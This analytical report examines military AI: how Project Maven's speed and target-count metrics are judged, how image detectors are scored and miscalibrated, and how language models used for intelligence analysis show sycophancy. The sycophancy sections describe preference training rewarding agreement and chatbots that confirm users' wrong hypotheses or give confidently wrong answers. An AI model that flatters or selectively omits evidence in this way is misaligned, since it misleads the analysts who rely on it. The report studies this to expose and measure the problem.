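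Hegseth also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could refer to either the behaviour of AI systems or agreement among Pentagon offices. In a speech, Hegseth said that the velocity metrics would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

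The case for this impatience is that older programmes, as Stanley told Congress, too often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem, and that soldiers stuck with bad tools also make mistakes. But a programme manager who reports monthly on speed, and has no comparable duty to report wrong nominations, has an obvious reason to cut testing first. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

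### Contracts, budgets and the 2022 audit

Spending on Maven has grown quickly. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir in May 2024 for up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion to meet expected demand. In a March 2026 memo, the deputy secretary made Maven a program of record, meaning a permanent programme with its own budget line, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for command-and-control software including Maven for that year. Budget officials say the money is meant partly to establish testing standards and accountability for performance, which suggests that common standards were not yet complete.

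These sums are good evidence that officials want more of the product, but a headquarters might want more of it simply because it is fast and convenient, so they are weak evidence that its nominations are correct. When DefenseScoop asked about the handover of Maven between agencies, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operational security. A former senior defence official found this hard to reconcile with Hegseth's online videos of strikes, and said that anyone so worried about secrecy "wouldn't be showing these videos every day about how many targets you're hitting".

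The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covered four contracts and one cooperative agreement awarded between September 2018 and February 2020, when Maven was mainly a project for analysing drone video. It found that the Maven team had monitored its contractors successfully, using metrics and procedures that the team had developed itself but not formally documented. The team then supplied written procedures, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation.

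The inspector was checking compliance with acquisition rules, so the favourable finding does not show how often the detections were right. Contracts like these usually include a surveillance plan that sets an acceptable quality level for each deliverable. Those levels would be close to a published test standard for Maven, but neither Hegseth's strategy nor Stanley's testimony gives any. The Maven team did hire a company called MORSE to run continuous test and evaluation, and the corps used its exercises as operational tests. But without the quality levels, an outsider cannot tell whether a contractor had to limit false positives or only to find more objects.

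### Ukraine's points and Vietnam's body count

Ukraine has an explicit reward for results. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, which the government first tried in 2024, drone units upload video of their hits, and officials in Kyiv check the footage and award points. Units exchange the points for drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. Ukrainian officials gave these values in the course of 2025:

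| Result | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Infantry soldier killed | 12 (previously 6, and before that 2) |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |

Officials revise the point values as military priorities change. A destroyed tank was worth almost seven infantry kills when each kill earned six points, and is worth just over three now that each earns 12. A capture earns ten times as much as an infantry kill, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that raising the reward for an infantry kill from two points to six doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed within a month. If so, units respond strongly to the point values, though some of the increase could have come from more diligent filming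 or from Russia sending more infantry forward.

Some soldiers complained to the BBC in July 2025 that crews tried to claim one another's hits, or struck vehicles that were already disabled, to earn points. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, but one would expect it under a scheme that awards points for filmed damage. A unit that deters an assault, and so has nothing to film, may earn fewer points than one that waits for the assault and destroys it. An advantage of the scheme is that its point values are explicit, so officials can see what they are rewarding and correct a bad value within weeks. The pressures on an American targeting cell are harder to see and therefore harder to correct.

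The points reward crews, and awarding them does not change any model's parameters. The verified videos could later be used as training data, and a model might then learn to recognise high-scoring targets, but that would be a separate step.

In Vietnam, a war of attrition without clear front lines, American commanders used the number of enemy dead as a main measure of progress, and officers' careers could depend on it. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed but only 748 weapons captured. An Army inspector general later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Only 2% called the body count a valid measure of progress, and 61% said that units often inflated it.

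Video verification makes it harder for a unit to claim a tank it did not destroy, but it does not show whether destroying the tank helped to win the war. Even an honest count in Vietnam would have had that weakness, because North Vietnam could replace its losses and was willing to keep doing so.

### Targets struck and results in Iran

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with help from Maven, according to O'Connor. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book on Maven, told Democracy Now! that the first-day total was "not exclusively down to AI". O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after one month, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) attributes that figure to a White House accounting of the first 38 days. The 38-day period fits better with the administration's count of 11,000 around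 day 32, and gives an average of about 340 targets a day.

The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, and described everything struck as a legitimate military target, although one of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. Such a list records what was struck but does not measure how much of Iran's air defence or command still worked afterwards. The first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His death must count as a great success in any system that ranks targets by importance, even though his son now leads the country.

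The war's political results were poor. In June, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of the war's stated goals. Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 17 June. The political scientist Michael McFaul called both the war and the deal blunders in the Hoover Institution's *Why the Iran War Failed* (2026). The memorandum did not bring a lasting peace. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) describes talks with Qatari mediators that ended without a breakthrough around the start of November. Within a week, Euronews reported new American strikes in *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, as O'Connor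 describes.

By July, Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios. The report shows that a force can work through most of its list without ending the war. The list may have run down because the force had destroyed nearly everything it set out to destroy, because Iran had hidden or moved what remained, or because the remaining targets lay outside the limits that political leaders had set. Each explanation implies something different about the software, but the total of targets struck is the same in all three.

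Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that this was a failure of measurement. He told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, without answering whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and focused on how many targets they struck at the expense of strategy. He adds that operators have very little time to review each target, and that a design flaw can cause outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

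One reply is that strategy was never the software's task. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed, and a targeting platform cannot decide whether to go to war with Iran or what terms to accept. Feldstein, whose complaint is mainly about leaders, would probably agree. A specification failure occurred at this level only if those leaders treated the count as a substitute for the result they wanted. Stanley's testimony is some evidence that they did, because it cites the number of targets and the speed of targeting as proof that the approach works. Frequent public announcements of strike totals also suggest this, although leaders may quote a number to the public without basing decisions on it.

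The other reply is that speed has military value. Klare reports that US military officials regard Maven's quick selection of targets as a combat advantage because it lets them keep disabling Iranian forces and stops Iran from rebuilding them. The argument is strongest for mobile targets. Manson describes a case from 2022 in which American analysts told Ukraine about a suspected Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. If the process had taken a day, the launcher would have been gone. Saving several hours matters much less for a factory or a headquarters building, which will still be there next week. Separate counts of mobile and fixed targets would therefore be more informative than a single total, as would figures for how many launches the strikes prevented.

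The war's outcome is poor evidence about the software. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed "yet again", with or without AI. If bombing alone seldom forces a government to give in, a perfect targeting system would have produced much the same result. Iran might also have done better against a slower campaign. But the war does show that striking 13,000 targets was not a reliable sign of approaching victory.

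### When every target is lawful

So far the worry has been that a count rewards wrong or useless strikes. The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany raise a different problem, which would remain even if every nomination were correct. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) sets out their argument as follows.

The law of war does not require a force to make every attack it permits. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process enough targets. Decision-support systems weaken this last limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day (Israel's former chief of staff has described a similar increase in Gaza). Over a year that would be 18,250 targets, about 180 times as many. A force can then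 make more of the attacks the law permits, and destruction can increase greatly without anyone breaking a rule.

The argument works best where a shortage of targets limits a force. Where a command already nominates more targets than it can strike, a longer list mainly changes which ones it hits. In Iran, the force had enough aircraft and munitions to get through most of its list, so the supply of targets may well have mattered there. But the list did run out, and even a system that can produce targets quickly is limited by how many there are to find, unless its users widen the definition of a target.

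Shereshevsky expects the effect to be worst when the parties hate each other enough that moral and practical restraint has already weakened. The argument is also most open to doubt in those cases, because a state that wants widespread destruction may pursue it without software. Shereshevsky accepts this as an open question and says that the argument rests on theory, not on empirical findings. O'Connor compares Cooper's report of an exhausted list with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War, when American bombers destroyed North Korea's cities without decision-support software.

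To answer the question, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without such systems, or follow one force before and after it adopted one. They would have to allow for changes in munitions, orders and the enemy's behaviour. A simpler check would be to track the average military value of approved targets as the list grew. If commanders began to approve lawful targets they had previously ignored as not worth striking, that would support the argument.

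The possible remedies Shereshevsky and Shany consider include presuming a strike unlawful if it relied on decision support and civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allowing strikes that rely on decision support only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky notes that "high-value" would be hard to define and that an enemy might respond by placing more forces among civilians. A fixed threshold would also be a new proxy. A force could stay below it by dividing one attack into several, much as a unit can raise its target count by splitting a compound into several targets.

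### What official counts cannot show about training

These records show what institutions report but cannot establish what any model was trained on. The total of 13,000 targets is not part of a detector's loss function, and public strike totals or lawyers' calls for caution do not reveal whether Maven's image models learned from careful or poor labels. A headquarters' output goals can still affect software indirectly, for example if staff lower a threshold to lengthen the target list or developers retrain a model on past approvals. An investigator would need the labelling instructions, threshold settings and training records to show that this had happened.

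One of the few public details about a training objective comes from Manson's reporting, not an official document. Manson told Democracy Now! that the aim in an early phase of the project was to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found it too hard to teach a model these categories and settled on two, people and vehicles. A model trained this way could score very well at finding people and still not help decide which of them a force may attack. Manson says the algorithms later improved, notably during American support for Ukraine from 2022.

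## Field tests: what detection scores show

Published accuracy figures for Maven's image models range from 10% to 80%. They come from different places and years, and most reports do not explain what the percentage measures. Interpreting the figures requires some knowledge of how engineers score a detector.

### How engineers train and score a detector

Annotators first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and give each box a label, such as "tank" or "truck". The detector learns to predict the boxes and labels, and it gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the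 images in frustration. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, has put out a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Engineers use the same kind of labels as ground truth when they test the detector, so a detector that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score well.

To score a detector, engineers run it on labelled images held out of training. They count a predicted box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the annotator's box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A common minimum is 0.5. If a box 10 pixels square sits 4 pixels to one side of the true one, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and the detection counts as wrong. The same 4-pixel shift on a 100-pixel box gives 0.92. Small objects are therefore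 harder to score well on. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that the objects NGA looks for from space fill about 0.02% of the view.

Suppose the test images contain four launchers and the detector returns six boxes labelled "launcher". The table lists them from most to least confident.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
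| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.80 | No | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.60 | No | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% |

Each row gives the result for a threshold just below that confidence. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision summarises the curve in one number. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of the precision values at the rows where the detector finds another launcher, here (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67)/4, or 0.85. A launcher the detector never found would count as zero in the mean. Mean average precision, the usual headline score for a detector, is the mean of this number over all object classes.

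A detector with an average precision of 0.85 can have a lower share of correct detections at a given threshold. A unit that set the threshold at 0.5 would get five detections, only three of them correct.

### What the score leaves out

Mean average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a unit has to choose one, and the best choice depends on how bad each kind of error would be, which the score doesn't measure. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the argument that a force could accept more errors at sea, where commercial ships would have had time to leave the area, than in a city. A detector might then be good enough to use at sea but not in a city, even if its score were the same in both.

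Averaging over classes can also hide a dangerous weakness. A detector with an average precision of 0.85 on 19 classes and only 0.10 on ambulances still scores 0.81 overall. If annotators never labelled ambulances separately, the weakness would not affect the score. Rare objects are hard to test. A detector that finds only 55% of ambulances will still find all five in a five-ambulance test about one time in 20, so a perfect result on so few examples is weak evidence that the detector is reliable.

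A correctly labelled object may still not be a lawful target. The label "truck" doesn't show whether the truck carries shells or flour, and a clinic can look much like an office from above. Labels can also go out of date. In Ukraine, according to Manson, the algorithms could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for damage assessment. If annotators had labelled both wrecks and working tanks as "tank", the detector would have earned credit in a test for finding either.

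A civilian study shows how a poor product can get a good score. *The Importance of Fit-for-Purpose Evaluation for Computer Vision in Archaeology* (Moncrieff, 2026) tested software that traces terraces on hand-drawn maps of fortified settlements in New Zealand. When the software found a real terrace, its outline was excellent, with an average overlap of 0.89 to 0.94. But for every four terraces it mapped correctly, it missed three and added three that did not exist. The overlap score did not reflect these errors because it covered only the correctly matched terraces.

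Moncrieff then checked whether the maps were good enough for calculating the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that archaeologists use. The maps were comparable with human tracing only when F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was above 0.80. Below 0.53 they were useless for quantitative work. An equivalent test for targeting would check whether officers reach the right decision about a strike with the detector's help, which is much harder to score than a bounding box.

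### Maven's reported accuracy

The earliest reports seem to conflict, but they could both be true, even of the same software. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. A detector that found 80 of 100 vehicles and also made 90 false detections would have 80% recall and 47% precision. "Accuracy" in the everyday sense, the share of all cases judged correctly, isn't well defined for a detector, because nobody can count the patches of empty ground it correctly ignored.

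The best-known comparison with people comes from Bloomberg in 2024. According to a summary on Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. These seem to be recall figures. If so, they don't count false detections, and a detector could reach 60% even if it also labeled every barn a tank. The figures also don't show how Maven changed over time, since comparing them with the 80% from the first trials would suggest that it got worse over six years, which is almost certainly wrong.

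Official statements since then give few numbers on errors. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection" among the ways Maven has helped commands, but it gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether the models have reached that level. Whitworth, again citing speed, told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge NGA's year was how quickly it ran its models on new images, and that the delay had fallen by 80%. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives no error rate either.

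NGA has begun accrediting image models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk reported that NGA had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, and had created a standard model card, a short description of a model. By May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Common criteria should make it easier for NGA to compare models, but outsiders would need the results to compare them too.

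Manson's reporting is less favourable. *Point, click, destroy* relates that Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. Manson also told The Wire China that accuracy on Chinese ships "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous collection of images and a successful demonstration on a destroyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most of the available percentages describe older models, and NGA's current models may be much better.

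### The Air Force test and false confidence

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under ideal conditions, when a sensor looked for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

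Under the new conditions, the program was 25% accurate but 90% confident in its answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so these numbers don't show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Air Force Times later described the 25% as a result from "real conditions", though Simpson was talking about a test.

The gap between 90% and 25% is a failure of calibration. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. Engineers check this by sorting detections into groups by confidence. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is

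Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*|,

where group *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *N* detections, *aᵢ* is the share of them that are correct and *cᵢ* is their average confidence. If all the Air Force program's detections had a confidence of about 0.9, the error was 0.65.

A detector can be inaccurate but well calibrated. If a program was right 25% of the time and reported a confidence of 0.25, its users would know to check everything or switch it off. With the Air Force program, a reviewer facing 100 detections would expect ten to be wrong, when in fact 75 were. Bartolucci and Vivo derived a rule for busy teams that, in one case, skipped any output with a perceived error risk below about 11%. Under that rule, the reviewer would check none of the 100 detections, which would be a sensible use of scarce time if the expected error rate were correct.

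Engineers can rescale confidence scores to match actual results, but this requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Detectors can also assign an unfamiliar object to a familiar class, as when early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Whether this was also a specification failure depends on what the Air Force had asked for. If the requirement was a good score on oblique images, then the requirement was wrong, and the program may have met it.

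### Terrain, season, sensor and deception

The Air Force test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it cannot show which change made performance worse. Reports on Maven have a similar problem, but they point to several separate causes.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rates dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson adds that the objects also differed, so the background may not account for the whole drop.

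Bloomberg reported that detection scores fell from 60% to 30% in snow. This is the closest to a controlled comparison because the object was a tank in both cases, but the tanks in the snow might have been of different types or harder to see for other reasons.

**Sensor.** A change of camera, altitude or viewing angle can alter an object's appearance even if the place and the weather stay the same. On boats with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking, and a second lens would probably help more than training the detector further. Manson found that late deliveries and bureaucratic infighting caused part of the trouble when the Pentagon tried to put Maven's algorithms on board drones. Poor results there don't necessarily mean that the detector was poor.

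**Decoys and camouflage.** Decoys lower precision by creating false detections, while camouflage lowers recall by hiding real targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, in which soldiers and marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. Finding it was the task in the exercise, but in a war the same detection could waste a missile. Deception can also exploit the software directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, cites research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image model read it as a speed limit sign. This example does not show how well such tricks work against military detectors.

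These causes need different solutions. Training on more images of snow can fix errors caused by snow, because the weather doesn't change in response to the training. But an enemy who learns that a force has retrained its detector can build a better decoy. If the decoy looks exactly like a tank to the camera, more photographs won't help, and the force needs another source of data, such as a thermal image or a radio signal.

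The best evidence that retraining works comes from Ukraine. According to Manson, detection scores there had fallen to between 10% and 30%, and the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Scores began to recover, though it took time. The team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. NGA now keeps many models because they "can be tailored to different" situations, Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. This should help, but someone has to notice when a model no longer suits the conditions. CSET recommends that commanders specify the time, place and context in which a system may be used, and that units certify repeatedly.

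### People alone and people with detectors

Maven's defenders say that its detectors have improved, that people also make mistakes, and that the fair comparison is between analysts with a detector and analysts without one. The recovery in Ukraine supports the first claim, at least within one campaign. Bloomberg's figures support the second, since soldiers failed to identify the tank 16% of the time. They also contradict a Maven team member's stronger claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

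In a few striking cases, the detector has outperformed people. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than one second. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Such cases show what a detector can add, but not how often it does so, because people tend to remember and retell the successes.

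A comparison of whole teams would depend on how the analyst and the detector divide the work. The following estimates treat Bloomberg's figures, 84% for the analyst and 60% for the detector, as recall and assume that the two miss tanks independently. If the analyst examines every image and the team reports whatever either of them finds, it finds 94% of the tanks. If the analyst only checks the detector's boxes, with the same 84% chance of recognising a real tank, the team finds 50%, fewer than the analyst would find alone.

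But the second arrangement covers far more ground. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites. Working alone, an analyst with time for only a tenth of the images would find about 8% of the tanks, compared with 50% with a detector, provided there was time to check all its boxes. The defenders are probably right about wide searches. The first arrangement is much safer for a last check for civilians before a strike, because the search doesn't end when the detector finds nothing.

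False detections add up in the wide search. At ten per square kilometre, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000, and analysts who wrongly accepted 1% would let 100 through. The analysts' checks may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Public data cannot show whether the team does better. Manson says that Maven's developers struggled to test accuracy partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that a direct comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can scan territory no human could cover. Outcomes, such as the civilian harm in Somalia that Shabibi examined, cannot show it either, because they reflect everyone else's errors as well as the detector's. Maven was not used in the 2021 American drone strike that killed ten civilians in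 Kabul, and a member of its team asserted that they would have lived if the Pentagon had deployed AI on drone feeds sooner. Better detection might have revealed bystanders, but it could not have established whether a suspect was a militant.

A proper test would give two groups of similar analysts the same images and the same amount of time, with only one group using the detector, and count both missed targets and false ones. It would report results separately for each terrain, season and sensor, and include protected sites. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep some results secret, because an enemy could use a table showing which camouflage works. Overall precision and recall for the two groups would reveal much less.

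## Tests of language models used for intelligence analysis

A language model's answer takes longer to check than a box that an object detector has drawn on a photograph, which an analyst can compare with the image directly. To check the answer, the analyst has to find the reports it is based on and any reports the model left out. The answer can also change with the wording of the question, so testers have to vary the questions as well as the data.

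### What armed forces use language models for

US forces have wide access to language models, but official announcements are vague about how the forces use them. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks. The stated aims were to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making", which could cover summarising reports, answering questions about a database, ranking sites or drafting options. Google's model Gemini is also part of GenAI.mil, the department's suite of AI tools, according to Small Wars Journal. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) mentions a plan to put the model Grok on classified and unclassified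 networks. The Dutch army is developing its own model, DefGPT, to help operators in wartime, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025).

Information about particular operations comes from press reports. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that the US military used Anthropic's tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and that the company's officials learned of this only afterwards. Military planners, including some in the Middle East, were still using the tools in March. These accounts do not establish what the models contributed, since "planning" could mean summarizing background reading or ranking the buildings to strike. One Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

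### How preference training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce answers that match the user's view even when that view is wrong. One likely cause is training on human preferences, which usually works as follows:

1. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A person marks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)).
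4. Developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Developers want accurate and useful replies, but the reward score predicts which reply a person will choose, so the reward is misspecified. The Asser Institute explains that people rate replies more favourably when the replies match their beliefs. A rater who cannot check the facts may have little else to judge by.

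A small bias among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer an agreeable but wrong reply to a correct but unwelcome one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the penalty in step 4 has weight *β*, training carried to its mathematical optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.41/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that used to give the two replies equally often would give the agreeable one 98% of the time. If raters had recognised the error often enough to prefer the correct reply 60% of the time, the same training would have made the model correct 98% of the time.

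Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may also treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request for support for it, or favour text consistent with what the user has already written.

Two studies from 2025 measured sycophancy in language models. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. These figures describe older models and could be far off for the ones now on military networks.

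Buyers can reinforce sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use a sycophantic model again. Hegseth's AI strategy makes usage one of the main grounds for funding a project. If analysts also prefer agreeable tools, the department could fund sycophantic ones even if no developer trained them to be that way.

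### An analyst's question about a site

In this invented case, an analyst suspects that a walled compound is a weapons depot, though it could be a school. The file holds eight independent reports. Four suggest a depot (trucks arrive at night, for instance), and each is twice as likely to appear if the compound is a depot. The other four suggest a school (a bus comes every morning, for instance), and each is three times as likely to appear if it is a school. The analyst starts with a 50% probability that the compound is a depot. By Bayes' rule, the whole file changes the odds to 16 to 81, a probability of 16%.

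The analyst asks a language model for evidence that the site is military. The model accurately summarises and cites the four supporting reports but leaves out the rest. If the analyst assumes those four are the whole file, the odds that the site is military become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Nothing in the reply is false, and the model arguably did what the analyst asked. It would be a clearer case of sycophancy if the analyst had asked what the compound was, remarked that it looked like a depot and received the same one-sided answer. Two other failures can look similar:

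| Failure | Reply about the compound | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | Cites an intercepted call that does not exist | Look up the cited source |
| Omission | Leaves out the school bus however the analyst words the question | Search the file for reports that the reply does not cite |
| Sycophancy | Leaves out or plays down the bus when the analyst has suggested a depot | Ask again with the opposite suggestion and compare |

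One reply can combine all three. Looking up citations works well against fabrication, but it would not have revealed any problem with the reply about the depot. OSINT Combine, an open-source intelligence company, similarly argues that agreeable replies are harder to catch than hallucinations because the facts in them are often accurate. It describes an exchange in which a chatbot reinforced an analyst's reading of some circular emplacements as mortar positions, though a single exchange doesn't show how often this happens.

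Summaries can also lose information about the sources. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on how language models make writing more uniform, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". An analyst may then give a rumour the same weight as a first-hand sighting.

### More confidence without more knowledge

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that selective evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose that a user has seen some data *d*₀ and picks a hypothesis *h*\* that fits them. An unbiased assistant would supply new data from the real world. A sycophantic one supplies data that would be typical if *h*\* were true, and the user, unaware of this, updates as usual:

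p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀).

Each round makes this user more confident in *h*\*. But the average belief across many users stays the same, because each hypothesis receives support in proportion to the number of people who already held it. If 50 analysts guess "depot" and 50 guess "school" before talking to the assistant, the split will be the same afterwards, but all 100 will be more confident.

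Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and between rounds a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions:

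| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but did not tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

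The result for the ordinary chatbot is the most worrying, because nobody had told it to confirm anything. The gap between it and the random sequences is large and statistically clear, but smaller gaps are less certain, and the one between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Dropout may also have affected the confidence figures, since 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group that received confirming sequences. Most people failed even with random sequences, but they became much less sure of their guesses, which is better for an analyst than being wrong and confident.

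### Whether users catch a wrong answer

A sycophantic reply would do little harm if users routinely caught its errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people catch a chatbot's errors, in three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong one on others.

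The first experiment had 359 participants. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

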